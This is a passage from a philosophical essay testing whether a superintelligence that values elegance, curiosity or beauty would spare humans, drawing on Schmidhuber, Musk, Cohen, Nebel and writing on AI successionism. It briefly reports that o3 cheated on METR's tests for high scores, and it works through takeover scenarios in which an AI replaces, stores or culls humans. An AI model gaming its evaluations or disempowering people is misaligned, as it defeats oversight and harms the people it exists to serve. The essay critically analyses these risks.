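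Suppose each string is a million bits long and each seed is 128 bits, which the device picks at random and keeps hidden. Until the device reveals the seed, the machine has to store the whole string. It can't find the seed by trial and error, because there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities, and testing a trillion trillion of them every second would take about 11 million years. After the device reveals the seed, the machine can store those 128 bits and regenerate the string from them, which saves up to 999,872 bits. The next device, with a new seed, allows the same saving, so by the formula these strings never become boring.

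Judging by Schmidhuber's own figures, a machine would probably save fewer bits by compressing a record of a person's life than by compressing the output of a simple device. He estimated that a brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits a second. If a machine recorded everything a person saw and heard at that rate, and learned to compress the record to almost nothing, it would save at most 100,000 bits for each second of the person's life. A device that printed a string and revealed its seed every second would save it about ten times as much.

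Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a hollow way to pursue understanding by human standards, but point out that a machine whose only goal was simple explanations would have no reason to avoid hollowness. They suspect that Schmidhuber imagined a person who likes simple explanations and never asked how to get as many as possible if nothing else mattered.

A defender can reply that the devices exploit a flaw in the measure but don't refute the idea behind it. All there is to understand about the strings is that they come from a generator, and the machine learns that from the first one. A better measure might count only new *kinds* of regularity, which is arguably what Schmidhuber had in mind. This is a good reply for Abecassis, because if premises 1 to 4 are true, the superintelligence is moved by real elegance and might find the devices as hollow as people do.

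The reply is less useful to anyone planning to build a machine around Schmidhuber's formula, because the machine would optimize for the formula it was given, much as o3 cheated on METR's tests to get high scores.

Correcting the measure wouldn't necessarily make humans valuable to the machine either. If only new kinds of regularity counted, it could explore unfamiliar branches of mathematics, or let artificial life evolve under a thousand different sets of physical laws. Humans would have to compete with all of these. Someone could add a rule that favoured humans, but that rule would then protect them far more than the machine's love of simplicity would.

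Schmidhuber's papers also describe curiosity as one motive among several. His machine can receive outside rewards as well, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, and he suggests adding these to the curiosity reward. That would protect humans if the outside reward was for protecting them and was large enough. But if a machine could get nearly a million bits of curiosity reward from each device, a modest outside reward would have little effect on what it did.

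### What humans find interesting

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, raised two caveats about the theory. The first, which he credits to Rayhawk, is that some things, such as Yudkowsky's devices, are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to humans. The second is that humans also prefer rewards that come in a form that stops them from having too much too soon. Looks traces this preference to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give far too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone who would otherwise watch a whole mystery series in one night, and be sorry the next day that it was over, may be glad that the episodes come out weekly. Looks thinks this preference often overrides the desire to learn as much as possible.

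His second caveat matters for premise 5 because a curious machine may lack the human quirk of savouring, though people may assume it would savour humanity. Without that quirk, it would have no reason to follow human history for thousands of years, as a reader follows a long novel. If it could learn the same things in a week by scanning every brain and archive, it would prefer to do that and go on to something else.

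Yudkowsky and Soares use an example from biology to show how easily people expect humane solutions. Early in the twentieth century, biologists wondered why foxes hadn't evolved to hunt less when rabbits were scarce, since restraint would spare the whole population from famine. They hadn't because a greedy fox usually leaves more descendants than a restrained one. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favored groups whose numbers grew slowly. None of the beetles evolved to eat less. Some laid fewer eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae.

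The beetles show that a process can satisfy a requirement in a way nobody would have chosen. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which, unlike natural selection, could know exactly which solutions people would find horrible. But that knowledge would lead it to avoid them only if it cared what people thought or needed their cooperation.

Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have relied on curiosity to keep people safe. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview, he said that all attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed." He expects that once somebody publishes a workable design, many users will give it different goals, often in conflict with human ones. He thinks the available resources and the laws of physics will then determine which goals help their machines multiply. On this view, an interest in humans would protect people only if machines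 that had it could compete with machines that didn't.

### Truth, curiosity and beauty

Musk's version of the argument is that a superintelligence would find humans interesting. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and seek the truth. His reason was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than people.

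Shin doubts that being interesting would be good for us. She mentions the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. The story proves nothing about real machines, but Musk's reason doesn't rule out a mind like the one it describes, which finds humans more interesting than asteroids and treats them terribly.

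By late 2025, Musk had added beauty. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) quotes him telling the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity are probably the three most important things for AI. In an episode of the *Moonshots* podcast dated 6 January 2026, he connected them to human survival, saying that "if AI cares about those three things, it will care about us" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

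He said that truth would keep an AI from going insane, and that curiosity would lead it to foster sentient beings, since they are more interesting than rocks. He also said that a sense of beauty would make the future great, but didn't explain how.

Musk used the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* to illustrate the danger of lies. As he tells it, the ship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them find out about it, so it kills them and delivers their bodies. Musk concludes that people shouldn't force an AI to lie. But the story is at least as much about a machine that does what its orders literally require and doesn't care about the crew. A perfectly honest machine could have the same fault, just as the cube machine strips the valley despite having accurate beliefs about it.

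Later in the same interview, Musk gave an example that counts against his argument about curiosity. He suspects that the world may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it will keep it going only while it stays interesting. He added that terrible things can still happen in an interesting simulation, and compared its makers to people who eat popcorn while watching soldiers die in a First World War film. Makers like that could keep humanity going because it was interesting and still treat people badly.

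The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes the same objection that Yudkowsky made to Schmidhuber. Humans may well be more interesting than rocks, but a superintelligence could create many other things, some of which would probably interest it more than humans do. Musk had told Patel that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same. thezvi replies that a machine that cared about this could make its robots differ.

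Musk also told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go, and so would want it to continue. thezvi answers that this question is easiest to settle if humanity goes nowhere. That is a little unfair, because ending humanity wouldn't show how its future would have turned out. But a curious mind could run many versions of that future from the same starting point, including some that went very badly for the people in them.

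Musk has not withdrawn the proposal, though he now often mentions care for people directly. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* reports him saying in early 2026 that a maximally curious AI is the safest kind, because humans are more interesting data points than gas and dust. That summer he told *The Economist*, according to a transcript on Cockatoo, that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He still considered truth-seeking most important for safety, but he also said that people should try to make sure the AI cares about humanity and wants people to be happy, and that the AI probably will. In October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that AI will control itself, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*.

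Despite his optimism, Musk didn't take back his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report on a July 2026 interview.

Musk's claim is weaker than Abecassis's. Abecassis thinks that enough intelligence will give an AI the right values, whereas Musk wants engineers to build them in. Musk could accept the orthogonality thesis and deny that elegance has any intrinsic value. So even if he is right that a curious, truthful, beauty-loving AI would protect humans, that doesn't show that a superintelligence built without those values would acquire them.

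If engineers can build in a love of truth and beauty, they might do better to build in concern for people instead. Musk could answer that such concern is harder to define, and that a clumsy attempt might do more harm than good. But beauty is hard to define too. Birkhoff's formula and Schmidhuber's would lead a machine to seek different things, and neither would lead it to seek human happiness.

### Symmetry, chickens and bulldogs

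"Truth" and "beauty" sound so attractive that people may assume good things will follow from them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, therefore tests the argument on symmetry, a duller property. If AI companies built a superintelligence that loved symmetry, someone could argue that it would never harm humans, because their left and right sides match and they make car wheels and other very symmetrical things.

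However, the machine could get much more of what it values by rearranging a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, or by replacing a city with factories that make wheels faster. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the argument to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in pods as a source of heat and electricity, although there are far more efficient ways to produce both.

They then consider a case more favourable to humans, in which the machine loves an unusual kind of symmetry that humans have to a remarkable degree. The people now alive would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible. The machine could make many clones of the most symmetrical person, or design new people who scored even higher. It would also have no reason to let them move around freely, since it could keep more of them by using fewer resources to store each one.

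Farm animals have already been through something similar. People have no cheaper way to make eggs than to keep hens, so there are billions of hens, many in miserable conditions. Farmers bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some now have breasts so heavy that they can't walk. Even farmers who know their cattle personally decide which ones may mate. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be many fewer cows.

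Some farms do treat their animals better than this. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to people who care at least a little about the chickens themselves and pressure the industry. Wanting eggs would never be enough to produce that pressure. A superintelligence could likewise treat humans well because it cared about them, but it would need that concern in addition to its love of symmetry, truth or beauty.

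Dog breeders are a closer comparison for a lover of beauty than egg farmers, who don't admire their hens. Bulldog breeders admired features of the dogs themselves, the flat face and broad head, and exaggerated them. As a result, many bulldogs now struggle to breathe, and most bulldog mothers need a caesarean. When a bulldog lives well, it is usually because somebody loves that dog and pays the vet.

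The same reasoning applies to truth. A machine that wanted as many truths as possible could print correct sums forever. If it preferred the sort of truths that people discuss, it could probably generate them with fewer resources than it would need to keep people and listen to them talk. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

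Their argument doesn't account for a mind that values variety, which wouldn't fill the universe with whatever scored highest. A stamp collector with unlimited money wouldn't buy a million copies of the most valuable stamp, because each further copy would add less to the collection, and eventually an ordinary stamp the collector lacked would add more. Humans could therefore have a place in the best collection without being the best thing in it. Musk's argument is more plausible if this is what he means, but it depends on humans offering something the machine can't easily get elsewhere.

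### Humans as a scarce source of data

A superintelligence might preserve humans out of scientific caution. Humans are the only known technological species that evolved without anyone designing it, so a superintelligence that wanted to predict what aliens might be like would have no other case to study. It also couldn't be sure in advance which details about humans would matter, and any it destroyed might be lost for good.

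If Bennett's slow growth law for logical depth holds, a mind that valued depth couldn't quickly replace what evolution and human history have produced. But Bennett measures depth in steps of computation, not years, so a machine that could carry out far more steps each second than a biosphere might make new deep things in much less time than evolution took.

Scarcity also gives the machine a reason to keep information, which is different from keeping people. Historians value the clay tablets of ancient Mesopotamia because they can't get more evidence of that kind, but they can read the tablets even though the people who wrote them are dead. A superintelligence might record every genome, language and brain in detail and then have little use for the people themselves. A defender of the argument could say that no record is complete, since nobody knows everything a person would have said or done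 in new circumstances. That is a reason to keep some people alive, or at least to keep the means of recreating them.

What a machine could learn from studying people is not a reason to keep everyone, because people have so much in common. Suppose it learned 100 units of something it valued from the first million people and half as much from each further million, and could learn 1 unit by putting the land and energy that a million people need into another project. The seventh million would yield about 1.6 units and the eighth about 0.8, so the machine would keep seven million people, fewer than one in a thousand of those now alive. These numbers are invented, and the returns might fall much more slowly. But for all eight billion people to be safe, the machine would have to learn more from the eight-billionth person than from any other use of the same resources.

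A defender of Musk could also argue that people keep producing new things, and that an archive of their past work can't replace what they have yet to produce. This is the best reason for thinking that the machine's interest would last. On Schmidhuber's theory, though, something new is interesting only if the observer learns from it. Someone who understood politics perfectly might find tomorrow's election news as predictable as yesterday's, apart from details that depended on chance. What humans produce would also have to stay more interesting than the work of other minds the machine could create, which might teach it more.

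If the machine did keep some people to learn from them, it might have a reason to leave them free. Captivity changes how animals behave, so biologists who want to understand chimpanzees study them in the forest as well as in zoos. A superintelligence that wanted to know how humans naturally live would spoil its evidence by caging them. In this respect, curiosity would be better for humans than a love of symmetry, which people in storage would satisfy just as well.

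But a biologist who doesn't want to disturb the evidence may also leave the animals to suffer. In the 1970s, researchers at Gombe in Tanzania watched a community of chimpanzees split in two. Over several years, the males of the larger group killed the males of the smaller one. The researchers learned a great deal by letting this happen. A curious superintelligence could have the same reason to let a war or an epidemic run its course, and it might start more of them if it wanted several to compare.

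People have also treated other people this way. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn what the disease does when it is left untreated. The researchers kept the men from getting penicillin even after it became the standard cure. They valued the men as a hard-to-replace source of true information, and treating them would have ended the study. Public outcry led to stricter rules for research on human subjects. Those rules came from concern for the subjects, and they often make it harder for scientists to satisfy their curiosity.

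## Whether valuing elegance would protect the humans who exist

A gardener who keeps his grandmother's rose knows that the nursery sells finer ones, but he doesn't want to trade it because he isn't trying to make the flower bed as beautiful as possible. A superintelligence that felt this way about humans would be far less dangerous than one that tried to maximise beauty or simplicity, and premise 5 is most plausible of such a mind. But the gardener keeps the rose because of his grandmother, and the elegance of humans would have to be an equally firm reason for a superintelligence to keep them.

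### Cherishing a particular thing

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could take their place. This conservatism has nothing to do with party politics. He imagines someone who destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person mistreats the first statue, as if it were only a container for beauty.

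Someone who promotes beauty cares how much of it there will be in the end, whereas someone who cherishes a statue cares about that particular statue. Cohen also describes a more personal way of valuing something, for its special relation to oneself, as the gardener values the rose. He adds briefly that people should accept some things as given.

The argument from elegance works only if the superintelligence cherishes humans. A superintelligence that only promotes elegance will keep them until it can make something more elegant from the same resources.

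Cohen's bias has limits, however. Ralf Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, states the rule as an inequality. If x and y are the values of an existing thing and its possible replacement, the replacement is justified only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing gets. Suppose the old statue is worth 100 and gets an extra 20. A new statue worth 115 would not justify destroying it, but one worth 130 would. Cohen calls his conservatism an "expensive taste" because it sometimes means giving up value to keep a valuable thing. A superintelligence might be able to design beings that it considered ten times as valuable as humans, and a bias of this size would not stop it from replacing them.

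Bader also finds an inconsistency in treating the bias as extra value. If the new statue is worth 110, an owner who makes the exchange loses 120 and gains 110, so she should refuse. But once the new statue exists, it gets an extra 20 as well. Looking back, she has lost 120 and gained 130, so she should be glad she made the exchange. A superintelligence could foresee this reversal and might see no reason to follow the earlier calculation. Bader thinks a more promising approach is to say that existing things have a status that others must respect, rather than extra value.

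### Why detecting elegance is not enough

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three possible reasons for keeping a valuable thing. One, from Cohen, is that the thing is valuable for its own sake. If this is enough, a superintelligence that correctly judged human elegance to be good in itself would have some reason to keep humans. Nebel doubts this is enough. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody insists on keeping one when a slightly better one is available. People may be sorry when the tide washes away a sandcastle, but that doesn't give them a reason to preserve it forever.

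*Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues that only one sub-type of value makes things worth conserving. Elegance seems a poor candidate for it. When mathematicians find a shorter proof of a theorem, they often stop teaching the longer one, and nobody thinks they have done anything wrong. Anyone who cares only about elegance has a reason to welcome anything that achieves more by simpler means.

Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason, which Nebel also discusses. He thinks people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value, and that valuing something involves an attachment to it. On this view, people favour what they have because they can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. But nobody has to become attached to every valuable thing, so a superintelligence could judge humans to be elegant and valuable without being attached to them, much as the wine buyer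 admires a Burgundy. Scheffler's theory would then give it no reason to keep them.

A love of elegance might even discourage attachment to particular people. In Plato's *Symposium*, Diotima argues that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another, so the proper object of love is beauty itself. Nebel and Cohen think this is a mistake, because people should care about the person and not only about a quality they share with others. But a mind that valued humans only for their elegance would have no obvious reason to reject Diotima's conclusion.

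Nebel's own proposal would protect people better. He thinks some things, most plausibly people, are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve them when it is good *for them* to go on existing. On this view, a replacement can't make up for the loss. Many philosophers also hold that nobody is better off for having come into existence, so concern for people's good gives no reason to create new ones. A superintelligence that accepted all this would have a reason to keep the people now alive, but the reason would be that death is bad for them, which has nothing to do with their elegance.

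A superintelligence might instead keep humans for their place in history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a source of value. The species that built the first superintelligence would certainly have that significance. But a superintelligence might need to keep only a few humans to preserve it, just as a museum may keep one early steam engine to show what they were like and let the others be scrapped.

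### More elegant beings

If humans are valuable because they are elegant, more elegant beings are more valuable. Suppose a superintelligence could design beings who thought, loved and made art as well as people do, but whose brains needed 2 watts instead of 20. It could run ten of their brains on the power that one human brain uses, and each being would be more elegant than a human. Premise 3 would then give the superintelligence a reason to replace humans, and the argument would need another premise to rule that out.

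*The Superwisdom Thesis* doesn't give a reason to keep existing humans if more elegant beings could replace them. Abecassis says superintelligence would leave elegant things undisturbed unless it could enhance them without losing elegance. Replacing humans with beings who need a tenth of the power seems to meet that condition. He also calls AI humanity's "evolutionary replacement" and compares making it to having children who eventually take their parents' place. He expects the replacement to preserve its makers, but others have drawn a different conclusion from similar premises.

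Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls such people AI successionists. According to the article's definition, which Torres (2026) quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it could become morally superior to humans. They therefore think it is wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values, and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct.

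The podcaster Daniel Faggella has a series, *Worthy Successor*, about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity," according to the page for *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, his interview with the philosopher Peter Singer. A successor could presumably fail to deserve this, as the cube machine would. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, understands Faggella to be arguing that people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro tentatively reads him as holding that what matters is "potentia", something like the spark of life.

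Shapiro once believed that AI would be humanity's successor and now disagrees, but still finds the arguments compelling. In Shapiro's view, humans are organic machines, and there is no scientific reason why they must always be superior to other machines.

The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defends a related view. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants, because natural selection applies to anything that causes similar things to exist later, and AIs inherit human culture even though they don't inherit our DNA. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. An AI that killed people's children would harm our other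 descendants, so by that test it would be less worth indulging.

A commenter replied that people care about particular people they know and about humanity in general, but rarely about descendants simply as descendants. This is close to Cohen's point. These attachments give people a good reason to oppose their own replacement, but they don't give a machine that lacks them any reason to spare humans.

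Successionists also need to explain why the earlier beings should disappear. Parents may believe their children will lead better lives than they did, but they don't owe it to their children to die. Shapiro's point that machines could become superior doesn't explain this, because superior ability might qualify a machine to run a power grid without making anyone else's life worth less. A successionist could say that humans would use up resources that the successor could use better. That is a serious argument if the aim is to maximise value, but Cohen rejects this reasoning.

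*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that successionist ideas will spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is comforting to see the replacement of humanity as heroic, desirable or inevitable. This may explain why some people find the view attractive, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Torres objects to the term "successionism" because it hides another group, who reject replacement by AI but want transformed humans to take over. These humans might have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. People disagree about whether an uploaded mind would be the same person or only a copy, so superintelligences might also disagree about whether uploading would preserve humanity or end it.

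Musk's position is unclear. In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success condition for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace humans. Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards, but if their value lay in starting something greater, they would have little left to do once it was running.

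### Worth that varies between people

Measuring worth by elegance would also rank people against one another. After a severe stroke, a woman may be unable to speak even though her brain still uses nearly as much energy as before. A man with kidney failure needs a large machine to do what most people's bodies do unaided. Both achieve less for the resources they use, so they would have lost some of their worth, and a child prodigy would be worth more than either.

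A defender could answer that the elegance belongs to the human design, which the woman and the man share with everyone else. This answer makes people equal again, but it also makes each of them dispensable, because a few thousand others could preserve the design.

Most accounts of equal worth base it on something other than elegance. Followers of Kant say that people have dignity, not a price. Nebel similarly separates a person's status from how well her life is going. The stroke is bad for the woman, which gives others a reason to help her, but it doesn't lower her status. Other philosophers start from the ability to suffer. On their view, the woman's pain matters as much as the same pain in a prodigy, and the pain of many animals matters too.

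Equal worth doesn't always protect people from replacement, though. Classical utilitarians give everyone's happiness equal weight, but they also want as much happiness as possible. Nebel points out that their view can therefore require someone to end one worthwhile life to create another.

| What someone's worth rests on | Would a stroke lower it? | Would it count against replacing her? |
|---|---|---|
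| Her elegance | Probably | Not if the replacement were more elegant |
| The elegance of the human design | No | Not if others had the same design |
| Her capacity for happiness and suffering, with the aim of maximising total happiness | Not in itself | Not if the replacement would be happier |
| Her status as a person | No | Yes |

Personhood is also an imperfect standard, because newborns and people with advanced dementia lack some of the abilities that philosophers often associate with it. One answer is to set a threshold above which people might be equals even though their abilities differ. John Rawls compared this to a circle, where every point inside is equally inside. A defender of elegance could also set a threshold, but one low enough to include everyone who has had a stroke would probably include beetles too.

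A superintelligence might also set either threshold above all humans, deciding that only minds like its own are elegant enough or count as persons. It would be harder to exclude humans if the criterion were the ability to suffer, because a person can be in agony however simple her mind seems to a superintelligence.

### The essay's isolated communities

Abecassis predicts that superwisdom would preserve the human design, but that the population would fall through demographic change, economic transformation and voluntary migration. He blames a population of eight billion for "systemic dysfunction", because human psychology suits small groups. He therefore expects superwisdom to support what he calls Self-Sustaining Isolated Societies, which would use only technology that doesn't overwhelm human nature. Some would be villages of 500 to 5,000 people, others networks totalling 25,000 to 100,000,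 and others small nations.

If birth rates were low enough, the population could shrink while everyone now alive lived to old age. But small communities don't require a small population. Eight billion people could live in 1.6 million villages of 5,000, so Abecassis needs another reason to expect fewer people. He also doesn't say how few would be enough.

He wants superwisdom to protect a combination of moderate intelligence, instinct and "romantic sensibility". A network of 100,000 people, one for every 80,000 now alive, could keep this combination going. Apart from the variety that the other people would have added, it is hard to find anything in his account that would make their absence a loss.

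Sheep farmers make the same distinction when they save a rare breed. They keep enough rams and ewes to avoid inbreeding, and the breed may do very well even though they send many of the lambs to slaughter.

Abecassis argues that superintelligence would not replace the earth with a perfect simulation, because simulating every molecule would take more resources than converting the earth would yield. That may be right, but a mind that wanted only to preserve the human pattern would not need to simulate every molecule. He also insists that the communities would not be zoos. That would depend partly on whether their members could leave, or could choose technology that superwisdom thought bad for them, and he doesn't discuss what would happen if they tried.

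### Keeping humans cheaply

The best defense of premise 5 is that people might survive even if a superintelligence valued their elegance only slightly and cared more about other things, because keeping them alive could take so little of its energy. The earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light. A superintelligence that had built machines all around the sun could leave humans all their daylight if it was willing to give up a billionth of its energy.

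Early on, however, a superintelligence would give up much more by sparing humans. Before it had spread beyond the earth, it would need the planet's land and metals for its own factories, and leaving them to humans might slow it down. Humans might also try to switch it off or build a rival, and the calculation about sunlight doesn't include that risk.

The small amount of resources humans need also matters less to a maximiser than it seems to. A superintelligence that wanted as much elegance as possible would compare how much elegance the earth could yield with and without humans, and the result would be the same whether it owned one planet or a billion. Needing little would help protect humans only if the superintelligence were willing to set resources aside for them even when it could get more of what it wanted by using those resources differently.

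Even slight regard for humans needs a cause, and the cube machine would not give up a single cube to save humanity. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online material, argues that people would have to work out how to make an AI care about them at least a little, and that this "doesn't come free". Training on human writing might produce some concern for people, but then their protection would come from the training, not from the machine's intelligence. If elegance is supposed to produce the concern, premises 3 and 4 still have to be true.

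The same page considers the hope that AIs would preserve humans as humans preserve nature. People do protect some species, but they prefer those that appeal to them for reasons other than elegance. They campaign for pandas, while less attractive species, such as the giant earwig, die out with little attention. Few people noticed when Australia's gastric-brooding frog disappeared in the 1980s, although its ability to turn off its stomach acid and raise its young in its stomach was at least as ingenious as any adaptation of the panda's.

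People might also want to change what they preserved. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with advanced technology might alter such parasites to cause less pain. A superintelligence could likewise keep humans but remove something it found abhorrent, such as loneliness or music. It might be right about some of these changes, as people may be right about the screwworm, but the humans it kept would differ from those who exist today.

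The comparison is somewhat encouraging. In 1987, when only 27 California condors were left, biologists caught the last wild one to breed the species in captivity. There are now several hundred condors, many of them in the wild. The biologists saved the species even though most people had never thought much about condors. But some people did care a great deal, and the birds had no say in the plan.

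### A letter to future AIs

Some writers have tried to give future AIs reasons to spare humans. Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) revises a 2023 letter by James Miller, Häggström and others, and is meant to appeal to a mind that doesn't already favour humans. Chakrabarti hopes it will end up in AI training data, but admits that the attempt is probably "quixotic".

Many of the reasons concern the AI's own interests. It may later find a use for humans, and preserving them might take fewer resources than bringing them back. It might be living in a simulation that tests whether it can be trusted. Aliens might judge it by how it treated its makers. Sparing humans could also help establish a norm that the machines it creates would follow. Chakrabarti adds that these benefits would justify the relatively few resources that humans need.

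Such reasons could influence even the cube machine, which is their great advantage over the argument from elegance. But they would protect people only while the machine was uncertain or afraid. If it concluded that there were no aliens and no simulation, it would have less reason to restrain itself. The machine could also satisfy several of these reasons by keeping a small population, or only the means of restoring one. Chakrabarti accepts restoration as a last resort and asks an AI determined to destroy humanity to make sure it can bring the earth back.

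The letter also appeals to morality. Chakrabarti suggests that there may be a universal morality the AI hasn't discovered yet, and that it might regret destroying humans before finding out. Humans may also be the only beings, apart from AIs, that create meaning. But the letter singles out a few people who produce extraordinary insights or works, and describes most of the others as the infrastructure and "genetic feedstock" that make such achievements possible. This attempt to explain impartially why humans are worth keeping again treats some of them as worth more than others.

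One of Chakrabarti's requests avoids this problem. The request is that an AI which believes it shares human values talk at length with a reasonably representative group of people before it replaces anyone. That would give at least some of the people now alive a chance to object, whatever the AI thought of their design.
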